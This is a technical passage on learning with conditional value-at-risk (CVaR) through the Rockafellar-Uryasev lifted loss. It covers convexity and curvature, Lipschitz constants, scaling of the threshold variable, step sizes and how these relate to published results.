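| Share w | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| CVaR | 80 | 74.3 | 65.8 | 51.6 | 65.8 | 80 |

An investor who minimises VaR puts all the money into one bond, while one who minimises CVaR splits it equally. VaR is concave in w here, with a local minimum at each end. With many assets there can be many such minima, which Rockafellar and Uryasev describe as a major obstacle to finding the portfolio with the lowest VaR.

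Convexity makes it easier to optimize several positions at once, as one of Rockafellar and Uryasev's examples illustrates. Mausser and Rosen had hedged a portfolio of Japanese shares and options by changing one position at a time until VaR was as low as possible. Rockafellar and Uryasev repeated this with CVaR at τ = 0.05 and got similar hedges, the best of which lowered CVaR from 2,022,060 to 363,556. They then adjusted four positions at once, which lowered it to 37,335.

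VaR can be convex in w, for example when losses are normally distributed and linear in w and τ is at most 0.5. VaR is then the mean loss plus a fixed, nonnegative multiple of the standard deviation.

### Lost curvature and smoothness

A function is strongly convex with constant μ if it stays convex after subtracting μ‖w‖²/2, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Its graph then curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. If the risk is strongly convex, a model whose risk is within ε of the minimum lies within √(2ε/μ) of the best model, which ordinary convexity does not guarantee.

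The loss w²/2 is strongly convex with constant 1, but its lifted loss is not strongly convex. With η = 1, the lifted loss equals 1 for every w between −1.41 and 1.41, because w²/2 is at most η there. The subgradient in w is therefore zero at w = 1 and η = 1, so subgradient steps from that point change only η until it falls below 0.5, the loss at w = 1. Only then does w begin to move. For any loss and any fixed w, the lifted loss consists of two linear pieces in η, so no lifted loss can be strongly convex jointly in w and η.

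CVaR itself keeps strong convexity. Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, state that if every per-example loss is strongly convex with some constant, CVaR is strongly convex with the same constant. This follows from translation invariance. For a fixed w, the amount μ‖w‖²/2 is the same for all examples, so subtracting it from every loss subtracts it from CVaR:

CVaR(ℓ) − μ‖w‖²/2 = CVaR(ℓ − μ‖w‖²/2).

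The losses on the right are convex in w, so their CVaR is too.

Rivera Cardoso and Xu study a learner that picks one action at a time and sees only that action's loss, like a doctor finding the right dose of a new drug. Their simpler algorithm takes gradient steps on the lifted loss. They need only convexity to bound the average CVaR of the chosen actions, but they assume strongly convex losses to bound the CVaR of the whole sequence of losses.

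Averaging over examples can make the lifted objective strongly convex near its minimum if the loss has a positive density around VaR, even though no single lifted loss is strongly convex. A learner usually cannot check this in advance, and proofs that assume strong convexity of each example's loss do not apply to the lifted loss.

The lift also removes smoothness (a bounded rate of change in the gradient), because the lifted loss has a kink wherever ℓ = η. For ℓ = w²/2 with η = 1 and τ = 0.2, the slope in w jumps from 0 to about 7.07 as w passes 1.41. Soma and Yoshida point out that this happens even when ℓ is smooth, and that a known generalisation bound for stochastic gradient descent when it uses each example more than once therefore does not apply. They replaced the plus function with a smooth approximation to avoid this problem.

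CVaR can itself have kinks, so the lift is only partly responsible for the nonsmoothness of the joint objective. Suppose z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the loss is (w − z)²/2 and τ = 0.5. CVaR is then the larger of the two losses, (|w| + 1)²/2. Subtracting w²/2 leaves |w| + 1/2, which is convex, so CVaR is strongly convex in w with constant 1, as the loss is. But it has a kink at w = 0, where the outcome with the larger loss changes.

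### Non-convex losses

The loss of a neural network is usually not convex in its weights, so the joint convexity in Rockafellar and Uryasev's theorem is generally lost, though the equality of minima still holds. For fixed weights, the lifted objective remains convex in the threshold η, so the best threshold for a given network is easy to find, and the difficulty lies in optimizing the weights.

On a finite sample, if the losses are continuous in w, lifting neither adds nor removes local minima:

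- Suppose w is a local minimiser of CVaR and η is its VaR. For any nearby pair (w′, η′), H(w′, η′) ≥ CVaR(w′) ≥ CVaR(w) = H(w, η), so (w, η) is a local minimiser of H.
- Suppose (w, η) is a local minimiser of H. Since H is convex in η, η must be a best threshold for w. The ends of the interval of best thresholds are entries in the sorted list of losses, and these move continuously with w. So each nearby w′ has a best threshold η′ close to η, and CVaR(w′) = H(w′, η′) ≥ H(w, η) = CVaR(w).

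If losses cannot be negative and a network is large enough to reach zero loss on every training example, then exactly the same networks minimise the training CVaR and the training mean, for every τ. The choice of objective can then affect only which of these networks the training method reaches.

One way to handle a non-convex loss is to replace it with a convex upper bound before taking CVaR, as Wang and colleagues do for travel demand. They judge a demand estimate by its regret, which is how much worse the resulting decision is than the best decision under the true demand. In one of their examples, the true demand on a route is 49 and the decision changes when the estimate passes 50. The regret is 0 for estimates up to 50 and 1 above that, so it is a non-convex step function. Because the true demand is fixed in this example, the CVaR of the regret is the same step function for every τ.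 Their convex bound makes the CVaR problem convex, and because CVaR is monotone, the CVaR of the bound is never below that of the regret. However, the estimate that minimises the bound may not minimise the regret.

In 2020, Soma and Yoshida kept the non-convex loss and proved a weaker guarantee. They assumed smooth losses in [0, 1] and no constraint on w. Their algorithm makes one pass over n examples, takes gradient steps on a smoothed lifted loss, and returns the pair (w, η) from a randomly chosen step. They showed that the expected gap between the lifted objective at this pair and the CVaR of the same w shrinks to zero. The slowest term in their bound is proportional to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many examples.

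The theorem guarantees that the lifted objective is close to the returned model's CVaR, but not that this CVaR is close to the best model's. For example, a network that loses 1 on every example, returned with η = 1, has a gap of 0 between the lifted objective and its CVaR, even though that CVaR is the worst possible. Soma and Yoshida also trained a three-layer network with ReLU units, which output the positive part of their input. The theorem does not cover this network because it is not smooth in its weights.

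Atenas, Jofré and colleagues (2026) proved in *Lower- and upper-C² integrands* that if a loss is lower-C² in w, the lifted loss is lower-C² in w and η together. This property is weaker than convexity. A loss is lower-C² if, near each point, it becomes convex after adding a large enough multiple of ‖w‖². Every twice continuously differentiable loss is lower-C², including the losses of networks with smooth units and a smooth loss function. The proof again uses the fact that the plus function is convex and never decreases.

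If ℓ becomes convex after adding ρ‖w‖²/2, the lifted loss may need ρ‖w‖²/(2τ), because it multiplies the part of the loss above the threshold by 1/τ, including any downward curvature. With τ = 0.05, that is 20 times as much. For CVaR itself, ρ‖w‖²/2 is enough if the same ρ works for every example, again by translation invariance. So CVaR keeps the curvature bounds of the per-example losses in both directions, while the lifted loss can lose all of the upward curvature and amplify the downward curvature.

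The result does not cover losses with downward kinks, which no quadratic term can remove. Atenas and colleagues give the example of phase retrieval, recovering a signal w from the sizes of its measurements without their signs. The loss (|a·w| − b)²/2, where b > 0 is the measured size, has a sharp peak where a·w = 0. The losses of ReLU networks can also have downward kinks. For instance, (1 − (w)₊)² is flat for negative w and turns sharply downwards at 0. For the losses the result does cover, the paper establishes only the structure of the lifted loss and leaves combining it with stochastic algorithms to future work.

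## How steep the lifted loss is

Convexity alone does not make a problem learnable from samples. Standard guarantees for stochastic convex optimisation also assume that each example's loss has a Lipschitz constant, and the error they allow grows in proportion to it. Applying them to the lifted loss requires its Lipschitz constant in the model and the threshold together. Since distances between pairs (w, η) depend on the units of the threshold, let η = λu for some positive scale λ. The lifted loss of an example z is then

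g(w, u) = λu + (ℓ(w; z) − λu)₊/τ,

which for λ = 1 is the lifted loss used so far. The scale affects both the steepness of g and the length of the range of u, so the constant below is only half of what decides a good λ.

### The subgradients

Let v be a subgradient of ℓ in w, so that its length ‖v‖ is at most G. A subgradient of g has a part for w and a part for u, and depends on where the loss lies relative to the threshold:

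- **Loss above the threshold.** The plus function has slope 1, so the subgradient is (v/τ, −λ(1 − τ)/τ), with squared length (‖v‖² + λ²(1 − τ)²)/τ².
- **Loss below the threshold.** The plus function is flat, so the subgradient is (0, λ).
- **Loss equal to the threshold.** The plus function has a kink, where its slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. The subgradients are (sv/τ, λ(1 − s/τ)).

At the kink the squared length is

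s²‖v‖²/τ² + λ²(1 − s/τ)².

This is a quadratic in s whose s² coefficient is never negative, so it is convex and its maximum over [0, 1] lies at an endpoint. The endpoint s = 0 gives the subgradient for a loss below the threshold, and s = 1 gives the one for a loss above it. A tie therefore never produces a longer subgradient than these two, and no subgradient of g is longer than

max{ √(G² + λ²(1 − τ)²)/τ, λ }.

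Since g is convex, this is also a Lipschitz constant for g.

The constant is exact in the toy problem. With λ = 1, τ = 0.05 and the outcome 4, the loss at w = 0 and η = 0 is 4 and the lifted loss is 80. At w = 1 and η = 0.95, the loss is 3 and the lifted loss is 0.95 + 2.05/0.05 = 41.95. The lifted loss falls by 38.05 over a distance of 1.38, which is a rate of 27.6. The formula with G = λ = 1 gives the same rate.

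The second term in the maximum, λ, exceeds the first only when the tail is large (τ > 1/2) and λ > G/√(2τ − 1).

### Exact and simplified constants

Soma and Yoshida published the constant for λ = 1, which is max{√(G² + (1 − τ)²)/τ, 1}. They misprint the maximum for a tied loss, but their final constant is correct. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, prove the same constant for losses that may be unbounded. The calculation doesn't use an upper limit on ℓ.

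Mansouri allows any λ and uses the simpler bound √(G² + λ²)/τ, obtained by bounding the two parts of the subgradient separately, by G/τ and λ/τ. With G = λ = 1 and τ = 0.05, the simpler bound is 28.3 and the exact constant is 27.6, so the two are close when the tail is small. At τ = 1, where the lifted loss is the larger of ℓ and λu, the simpler bound is 1.41 and the exact constant is 1. The simpler bound is never more than twice the exact constant, because the triangle inequality shows it is at most √(G² + λ²(1 − τ)²)/τ + λ, and neither term exceeds the exact constant.

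The same Lipschitz constant applies after the kink is smoothed. The smoothed plus function that Soma and Yoshida use still has slopes between 0 and 1, so the gradients of the smoothed loss have the same form as the subgradients of the original loss at a tie.

### Why the tail mass appears in the denominator

With τ = 0.05, the tail is the worst 5% of examples, so each tail example has to count twenty times for the average over all examples to equal the average over the tail. The reweighting form of CVaR has the same factor, since it caps each example's weight at 1/τ = 20. In a sample of 100, the tail holds five examples, and each has a weight of 1/5 in the CVaR, compared with 1/100 in the mean.

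If every example's loss has Lipschitz constant G in w, so does the CVaR, as Rivera Cardoso and Xu note. The CVaR is the largest of many reweighted mean losses. Each has constant G because its weights average to 1, and taking the largest does not increase the constant. The factor 1/τ therefore comes from the lifted loss of single examples, where it describes only the longest subgradient, and typical subgradients can be much shorter.

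Methods that avoid the lifted subgradients tend to have 1/τ in their sampling error instead. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR*, study a network of agents that can only observe their own losses. Each agent moves its model slightly in a random direction, samples several losses there, and uses their CVaR to estimate a slope. The bound on the length of this estimate does not involve τ, but the bound on the error from using the sampled CVaR in place of the true one is proportional to 1/τ.

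The factor also appears when the model is fixed and the data change. The objective in *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) is a portfolio's loss plus ρ times the lifted loss. As the asset returns change, this objective changes 1 + ρ/τ times as fast when the loss is above the threshold as when it is below, which is 21 times for ρ = 1 and τ = 0.05.

### Conditions on the original loss

The lifted constant is finite only if G is, which means that one G must cover every example and every model in the allowed set. Two common problems fail this condition:

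- **Squared error on an unbounded set.** The slope of w² is 2w, which has no upper limit. With τ = 0.05 and η = 0, the lifted loss is 20w² and its slope is 40w.
- **A linear model with unbounded features.** For a feature vector x and an outcome y, the absolute error |w·x − y| has slope ‖x‖ in w, apart from its kink. If feature vectors can be arbitrarily long, no G covers all examples, even when the set of models is bounded.

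Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show that a learner can fail completely in such cases. In round numbers, one of their constructions has a single weight w in [−1, 1], squared error (wx − y)² and a sample of 100 examples, all with x = 1 and y = −1. The sample could have come from either of two populations. In one, every example is the same. In the other, one example in 20,000 has x = 20,000 and y = 0, and more than 99% of samples of 100 contain no such example.

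If the learner returns w ≥ −1/2, its loss is at least 1/4 on every example in the uniform population, where w = −1 has zero loss. If it returns w < −1/2, its mean loss is at least 5,000 in the other population, where w = 0 has a loss of at most 1 on every example. So the learner always does badly in one of the two populations. The same example makes CVaR learning fail at every τ, because CVaR is never below the mean and equals the loss when all losses are the same.

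Bounding the models and the features restores the condition. Suppose ‖w‖ ≤ R, ‖x‖ ≤ r and |y| ≤ Y. The table gives the resulting constants for three common losses and their values at R = 3, r = Y = λ = 1 and τ = 0.05.

| Loss | Bound on G | Value of the bound | Lifted constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | r | 1 | 27.6 |
| Logistic loss, labels ±1 | r | 1 | 27.6 |
| Squared error | 2r(Rr + Y) | 8 | 161 |

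Absolute error and logistic loss need only bounded features for a finite G. Squared error also needs bounded models and bounded outcomes.

If the features are not bounded, a learner can clip them by shrinking any x longer than r to length r. The loss stays convex because the clipped features do not depend on w, so the prediction is still linear in w. But clipping changes the problem. In the example above, clipping to length 1 turns the rare x of 20,000 into 1, so the model w = −1 has a loss of 1 on that example instead of 400 million. The guarantee then covers the clipped loss, and it applies to the deployed model only if that model also clips its inputs.

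Holland and Haress tested their method on linear regression with normal, log-normal and Pareto noise. The method runs subgradient descent on the lifted loss over several parts of the data and uses a robust CVaR estimate to choose among the results. They say that absolute error meets the Lipschitz condition even when the noise is unbounded. They are right about the noise, because the slope ‖x‖ does not depend on the outcome. But they drew the features from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so strictly the condition fails for absolute error too. This probably made little difference in their experiment, because among 500 examples with two standard normal features each, the longest feature vector has a median length of only about 3.6. Under squared error, which violates the condition more severely, their method remained competitive with three baselines.

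Atenas and colleagues show that the lifted loss also inherits a weaker condition. If each example's loss has its own Lipschitz constant near a given w, and a given power of these constants has a finite mean, then the lifted loss has the same property near (w, η) for every η. Absolute error with normal features satisfies this condition, because each example's constant is ‖x‖, which has finite moments of every order. Guarantees that assume one constant for all examples still do not apply to this loss.

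### Clipping the loss

Clipping the loss itself, by replacing ℓ with min(ℓ, c) for some cap c, bounds the loss but can make it non-convex. For example, |w| capped at 1 is 0 at w = 0 and 1 at w = 2, but at the midpoint w = 1 it is 1, which is above the average of 0.5. The lifted loss is then also non-convex, because lifting a non-convex loss never makes it convex.

A smooth cap also makes the loss non-convex. One truncation in *Learning with Non-Convex Truncated Losses by SGD* (2018) replaces a loss x with c·log(1 + x/c). With c = 1, the squared loss w² becomes log(1 + w²), which has Lipschitz constant 1 but curves downwards once |w| exceeds 1. The paper justifies truncation when the data contain large noise, where a huge loss probably comes from a bad example. Truncation suits CVaR poorly, because the largest losses are the ones the learner wants to reduce, and a hard cap removes their slope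 entirely.

A loss can also be bounded without clipping. For one of his lower bounds, Mansouri takes linear losses with slope at most B/D, which vary by at most B over a set of diameter D, and shifts them all by the same constant so that they lie in [0, B]. The constant must be the same for every example, because different shifts can change which model minimizes CVaR. Suppose w lies in [0, 1], τ = 0.5, and two equally likely examples have losses w and 11 − w. CVaR is the larger loss, 11 − w, which is lowest at w = 1. Subtracting 10 from the second loss makes CVaR the larger of w and 1 − w, which is lowest at w = 0.5. Different shifts would not change which model minimizes the mean loss, because they lower every model's mean loss by the same amount.

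### The range of the lifted loss

If ℓ and the threshold η both lie in [0, B], the lifted loss lies in [0, B/τ]. The lower bound holds because both of its terms are at least 0. For a fixed η, the lifted loss is largest when ℓ = B, where it equals η + (B − η)/τ. This does not increase with η, so the maximum is B/τ, at η = 0. In the toy problem, where B = 4, the lifted loss reached this maximum of 80 at w = 0 and η = 0.

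Methods that assume a bounded loss must use B/τ in place of B. For instance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of a sample mean in proportion to the range of the values. With 10,000 examples and values in [0, 1], the sample mean is within 0.014 of the true mean with probability at least 95%. If the original loss lies in [0, 1] and τ = 0.05, the lifted loss can reach 20, so the bound for a fixed model and threshold grows to 0.27. Reducing it to 0.014 would take 400 times as many examples.

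Using the narrower range would give a false guarantee. Suppose the original loss is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. At η = 0 the lifted loss is 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and the average of 10,000 such values has a standard deviation of about 0.044, more than three times the supposed error limit of 0.014. The limit of 0.27 is valid but pessimistic here, because Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range and not on how rarely the lifted loss comes near its maximum.

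Rivera Cardoso and Xu use the wider range when they bound the error of a sampled CVaR. Their bound holds for all thresholds at once and contains the square root of the product of the range and the Lipschitz constant in the threshold. Both factors are of order 1/τ, so the bound is too.

Soma and Yoshida, by contrast, define the lifted loss as taking values in [0, 1], although it can reach 1/τ. This does not affect their bound for a single pass over the data, whose proof needs only the lengths of the subgradients and the diameter of the set. For repeated passes, they borrow a lemma that, as stated, covers only losses in [0, 1] and so does not apply to the lifted loss. Multiplying the lifted loss by τ would bring it into that range, but the resulting error bound would have to be divided by τ to apply to CVaR.

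## Scaling the threshold and the shape of the parameter set

The model parameters w and the threshold η have different units. The threshold is a loss, measured in dollars for example, while w might hold the weights of a linear model. The Euclidean distance between two pairs (w, η) therefore depends on the unit of loss. If two pairs differ by 3 in w and by 4 dollars in η, their distance is 5 when η is in dollars. When η is in cents, the difference in η is 400 and the distance is about 400.01.

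The steps and guarantees of gradient methods depend on such distances, so an arbitrary choice of units can change both. Substituting η = λu lets the learner choose the scale through λ.

### A longer set or a steeper loss

Let W be the allowed set of models, with diameter at most D. If η ranges over [0, B], then u = η/λ ranges over [0, B/λ], and the pairs (w, u) fill the set W × [0, B/λ]. Its diameter is at most

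√(D² + B²/λ²).

Increasing λ shortens this set in the u direction but makes the lifted loss steeper, because one unit of u then represents a larger amount of loss. The steepness is at most √(G² + λ²)/τ, the simpler of the two Lipschitz constants derived above.

The standard guarantee for gradient methods on n examples is steepness times diameter, divided by √n. Soma and Yoshida's bound for a single pass has this form, with B = 1 and λ = 1. Since n does not depend on λ, the best λ minimises the product of steepness and diameter.

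Mansouri finds it by squaring the product and multiplying out:

τ² × product² = (G² + λ²)(D² + B²/λ²) = G²D² + B² + G²B²/λ² + λ²D².

Only the last two terms depend on λ. Multiplied together they give G²B²D² for every λ, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting G²B²/λ² = λ²D² gives

λ² = GB/D.

Each of the two terms is then GBD, the whole expression is (GD + B)², and the product is (GD + B)/τ.

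The best λ is the geometric mean of G and B/D. Setting λ = G makes the bounds on the slope in w and in u equal, while setting λ = B/D makes the set as long in u as in w. These two choices coincide only when B = GD. At the best λ, the set is √(B/(GD)) times as long in u as in w, and the slope bound in u is the same multiple of the slope bound in w. In the toy problem of guessing an outcome of 0, 1 or 4, G is 1 and both D and B are 4, so the best λ is 1 and rescaling gains nothing.

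The exact Lipschitz constant gives a slightly smaller product. For τ at most 1/2, that constant is √(G² + λ²(1 − τ)²)/τ at every scale. The same steps then give λ² = GB/((1 − τ)D) and a product of

(GD + (1 − τ)B)/τ.

The gain is at most a factor of 1/(1 − τ), or about 5% at τ = 0.05.

### A numerical comparison

Suppose G = 2, D = 10, B = 100 and τ = 0.05. The best λ is √20, about 4.47, and the product there is (20 + 100)/0.05 = 2,400. The table compares this λ with three other scales. Its last column gives the number of examples at which the guarantee, the product divided by √n, drops to 20. Changing the model changes every loss, and therefore CVaR, by at most GD = 20, so even a model picked at random has an excess risk of at most 20, and a guarantee above that is uninformative.

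| Scale λ | Diameter | Lipschitz bound | Product | Examples needed for a guarantee of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 40.05 | 40,100 | 4.0 million |
| 1 | 100.5 | 44.7 | 4,490 | 50,500 |
| 4.47 | 24.5 | 98.0 | 2,400 | 14,400 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 2,000 | 20,100 | 1.0 million |

With the exact Lipschitz constant, the best product is 2,300, at λ = 4.59.

The learner does not need the exact best λ. If λ is too large or too small by a factor k, the squared product becomes ((GD + B)² + GBD(k − 1/k)²)/τ². Since GBD is at most (GD + B)²/4, the product grows by a factor of at most (k + 1/k)/2. This factor is 1.25 for k = 2 and about 5 for k = 10. An estimate of G that is four times too high makes λ only twice too high, so it increases the product by at most 25%.

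A learner who knows only G can set λ = G, and one who knows only B and D can set λ = B/D. Both choices give the product √2 × √(G²D² + B²)/τ, which is at most √2 times the best value. In the example, λ = 2 and λ = 10 both give about 2,880.

How much leaving λ at 1 increases the product depends on the loss. For the linear models considered earlier, with ‖w‖ ≤ 3 and features and outcomes of size at most 1, absolute error has G = 1, B = 4 and D = 6. Setting λ = 1 then gives a product of 204, close to the best value of 200. Squared error has G = 8 and B = 16, and λ = 1 gives 2,760, compared with 1,280 at the best scale.

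### Scale as a choice of step sizes

A learner can get the effect of λ without introducing u. With η = λu, gradient descent on (w, u) with step s is the same as gradient descent on (w, η) with step s for w and λ²s for η. If h is the slope of the lifted loss in η at the current point, the slope in u is λh. A step therefore moves u by −sλh and the threshold η by −λ²sh. Projection preserves the equivalence because it acts on w and u separately, and clipping u to [0, B/λ] is the same as clipping η to [0, B].

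The next table applies this to the example with n = 10,000, with s at its standard value, the diameter divided by the product of the Lipschitz bound and √n. A data point with a loss above the threshold has a slope of up to G/τ = 40 in w. A data point with a loss below it leaves w unchanged and lowers η by one step.

| Scale λ | Step for w | Step for η | Largest move of w on one example | Fall in η on one example |
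|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 4.47 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

At λ = 0.1, a single example can move w across the whole set, but the threshold falls by at most 25 in the entire run, so it cannot get below 75 if it starts at 100. At λ = 100, the threshold can cross its range in 200 steps, but w moves much less. If one example in twenty lies above the threshold, the run has about 500 such examples, and together they move w by at most 1, a tenth of the set's diameter.

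Treating the two variables separately from the start leads to the same result. The tool is regret, the total loss of a sequence of choices minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, shows that gradient descent with step s has regret of at most

D²/(2s) + sL²n/2

over n rounds, on a set of diameter D with slopes no longer than L. The best step is s = D/(L√n), and the regret is then at most DL√n.

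We can combine the bounds for w and η by replacing each lifted loss with its tangent at the current point, using the subgradient as the slope. Because the lifted loss is jointly convex, it never falls below the tangent, so the regret on the tangents is at least as large as the regret on the lifted losses. Each tangent is linear, and its slope has one part for w and one for η. Orabona and Pál (2015) point out in *Scale-Free Algorithms for Online Linear Optimization* that for linear losses on a product of sets, a learner can run a separate algorithm on each set, and the total regret is the sum of the separate regrets.

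- For w, the diameter is D and the slopes are at most G/τ, so the best step is Dτ/(G√n) and the regret is at most GD√n/τ.
- For η, the interval has length B and the slopes are at most 1/τ, so the best step is Bτ/√n and the regret is at most B√n/τ.

The total is (GD + B)√n/τ. Dividing by n gives (GD + B)/(τ√n), which is the guarantee at the best λ. The ratio of the step size for η to the step size for the parameters is GB/D, which equals the best λ². For τ at most 1/2, the slopes in η are at most (1 − τ)/τ in absolute value, and using this bound recovers the sharper total.

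Orabona's method of checking units, as physicists do, shows in advance that w and η need different step sizes. A slope has the unit of loss divided by the unit of the variable. A step size times a slope must have the unit of the variable, so the step size has the variable's unit squared, divided by the unit of loss. Since η is measured in units of loss, its step size is too. The step size for w has the squared unit of w per unit of loss, and one number cannot have both units.

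### Normalising the losses

Many analyses, including Soma and Yoshida's, do not choose a scale explicitly because they assume that losses lie in [0, 1] and use one step size for both variables. Dividing every loss by B removes the dependence on the unit of loss, such as dollars or cents, but it also fixes a scale, because λ = 1 for the normalised losses is the same as λ = B for the original ones. In the example, this is the λ = 100 row, whose product is more than four times as large as the one without normalisation.

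Normalising the models as well, so that W has diameter 1, works better. This amounts to λ = B/D, one of the two simple rules, and gives a product of diameter and gradient bound at most √2 times the best. *Adaptive Bound Optimization for Online Convex Optimization* (2010) gives a related result for sets shaped like a stretched ball. Rescaling such a set to a round ball before running an adaptive gradient method never worsens the regret bound, and can make it arbitrarily better when most directions are much shorter than the longest one.

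The other simple rule, λ = G, appears in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They minimise the worst expected loss over distributions near the data, a family of problems that includes a smoothed version of CVaR. Their losses may be non-convex, so they look for a model where the gradient of the robust objective is close to zero. They prove that the norm of this gradient is at most the norm of the lifted objective's gradient in w plus G times the absolute value of its slope in η.

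The factor G comes from the weights on the examples. Moving a wrong threshold to its best value shifts all the weights in the same direction, and the total shift equals the size of the slope in η. Each unit of weight multiplies a gradient of length at most G, so the gradient in w changes by at most G times the size of that slope. With η = Gu, the slope in u already includes the factor G, so a small gradient in (w, u) is enough. Their theorem uses neither a diameter nor a loss range, so they could not apply the rule λ² = GB/D.

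*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* tests a different normalisation, which divides the losses by the threshold itself to make the setting of a smoothing parameter less dependent on the size of the losses. This did not materially change the CVaR of the regret in any tested setting. However, the paper does not learn the threshold by gradient steps. Its main experiments set the threshold to a quantile of the losses in each minibatch, which gave nearly the same CVaR as solving for the exact threshold of the smoothed objective, usually in less time. A threshold computed this way rescales automatically when the unit of loss changes and needs no step size.

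### Adaptive steps

Adaptive methods set the step from past slopes, so they might find the right scale by themselves. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) proves better regret bounds for gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each coordinate than with a single global rate. AdaGrad, a well-known method of this kind, divides each coordinate's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared slopes.

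For w, shrinking the steps as the slopes grow accounts for the unit of loss, since measuring the loss in cents instead of dollars makes the slopes a hundred times as large. This doesn't work for η, because the slope of the lifted loss in η is 1 when the loss is below the threshold and −(1 − τ)/τ when it is above, whatever the unit. These slopes contain no information about the size of the losses, so the learner has to supply it by making the step for η proportional to B, the length of the interval [0, B].

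*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a threshold that a learner updates after every new loss. The analysis maps the loss range to [0, 1], which multiplies the threshold's step by the length of the range. Each update picks the threshold that minimises the sum of the past lifted losses plus a penalty for distance from the middle of the interval. The penalty's weight grows with the square root of the sum of past squared slopes, so there is no learning rate to tune.

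The regret of the threshold alone is then at most three quarters of that square root. With τ = 0.05, every slope has size 19 in the worst case, so every square is 361. But if the threshold is near VaR, one loss in twenty exceeds it, and the average square is 0.05 × 361 + 0.95 × 1 = 19. The regret bound is then smaller than in the worst case by a factor of about 4.4, and the method takes correspondingly larger steps.

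### Separate steps in Meng and Gower's method

*A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (Meng and Gower, 2023) gives an algorithm for CVaR that, at each step, minimises an approximation of the lifted loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current point. A single penalty weight leads to what Meng and Gower call a "clash of units" between the model and the threshold, so they give each its own weight, which acts as its step size. Their proof rescales the threshold by the square root of the ratio of these weights, which is again the change of units η = λu.

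The best steps in their theory have the ratio GB/D, except that the distances from the starting point to the best model and the best threshold replace D and B, and an average over the examples replaces G. If all examples share the constant G, their guarantee is

√2 × (G × distance in w + distance in η)/(τ√(n + 1)).

It has the same form as (GD + B)/(τ√n), but a good starting point makes it smaller.

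G and these distances are usually unavailable, so the default settings use ℓ₀, the average loss of the starting model. At iteration t the threshold's step is cℓ₀/√t and the model's step is c/(ℓ₀√t), which leaves only c to tune. The ratio of the threshold's step to the model's is ℓ₀², which corresponds to λ = ℓ₀.

This default adjusts to the unit of loss but not to the unit of w. Multiplying all the features of a linear model by 10 makes G ten times as large and D a tenth as large, so the best λ is ten times as large, but ℓ₀ for the same starting predictions doesn't change. In the example above, a starting loss of 30 would give a product of 6,340, which is worse than at λ = 1. But if the same losses were measured in cents, λ = 1 would give a product equivalent to 400,000 in dollars, while the default would still give the equivalent of 6,340.

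Meng and Gower compared three methods at τ = 0.05: ordinary subgradient descent, their approximation with a single step size, and their approximation with two. On synthetic data, they ran each for 100,000 iterations with values of c from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴. For squared and logistic loss, both versions of their method reached a low CVaR over a much wider range of c than subgradient descent did. For absolute loss, the difference was barely noticeable. Most of the gain comes from the better approximation, since the version with a single step size has it too. Adding a second step size had a smaller effect. It often widened the range of good values, which often included c = 1.

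On two real regression datasets, c = 1 was at or near the best value for the version with two steps, but the version with one step did slightly better when tuned. On two classification datasets, c = 1 was not close to the best value. The separate steps therefore made tuning easier in these tests but did not give a lower CVaR than a well-tuned single step.

### Narrowing the threshold interval

The term B in (GD + B)/τ appears only because the threshold could lie anywhere in [0, B]. If the learner knows an interval of length R that contains the VaR of the best model, R replaces B. The best scale then satisfies λ² = GR/D, and the product becomes (GD + R)/τ.

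Any model with a known CVaR gives such an interval. Suppose some allowed model in the example has a CVaR of 30. The best model's CVaR is then at most 30, and so is its VaR, since VaR never exceeds CVaR. Restricting the threshold to [0, 30] reduces the product from 2,400 to (20 + 30)/0.05 = 1,000.

Knowing the VaR of one allowed model also narrows the range for the threshold. Switching to another allowed model changes each loss, and therefore VaR, by at most GD. If the first model has a VaR of 25, every allowed model has a VaR between 5 and 45. Combined with the cap of 30, this leaves a range of [5, 30] and a product of 900.

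In practice the learner has to estimate these numbers, and when τ is small, an interval that is too low can raise the objective much more than one that is too high. For a fixed model, the slope of the lifted objective in η lies between −(1 − τ)/τ and 1. If the interval ends a distance e below the best model's VaR, the lowest attainable objective rises by up to e(1 − τ)/τ, which is 19e at τ = 0.05. If the interval begins a distance e above that VaR, the rise is at most e. A learner who is unsure should therefore set the upper end high.

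### What scaling leaves unchanged

Rescaling the threshold does not change which models minimise the lifted objective, their CVaR or, after converting back, their thresholds, because (w, u) in the rescaled problem has the same lifted loss on every example as (w, λu) in the original. The scale affects only the path a gradient method takes and the resulting guarantee.

No scaling of the threshold removes the factor 1/τ. Even if a learner knew the best model's VaR exactly and could set R = 0, the product would still be GD/τ. In the example this is 400, twenty times the value of 20 for minimising the mean loss over the same models.

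## Running standard convex methods on the lifted loss

Each record z yields one lifted loss, which is a convex function of the model w and the scaled threshold u, where η = λu. So n independent records yield n independent lifted losses, and a learner can give these to any method for stochastic convex optimisation. Suppose the method returns a pair (ŵ, û). Then

CVaR(ŵ) − min CVaR(w) ≤ H(ŵ, λû) − min H(w, λu).

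The inequality holds because H is never below CVaR and the two minima are equal. In the toy problem of guessing an outcome of 0, 1 or 4, with τ = 1/3, suppose the method returns w = 2.5 with a threshold of 3. The lifted objective is 3, 1 above its minimum of 2. The CVaR of w = 2.5 is 2.5, 0.5 above its minimum, also 2.

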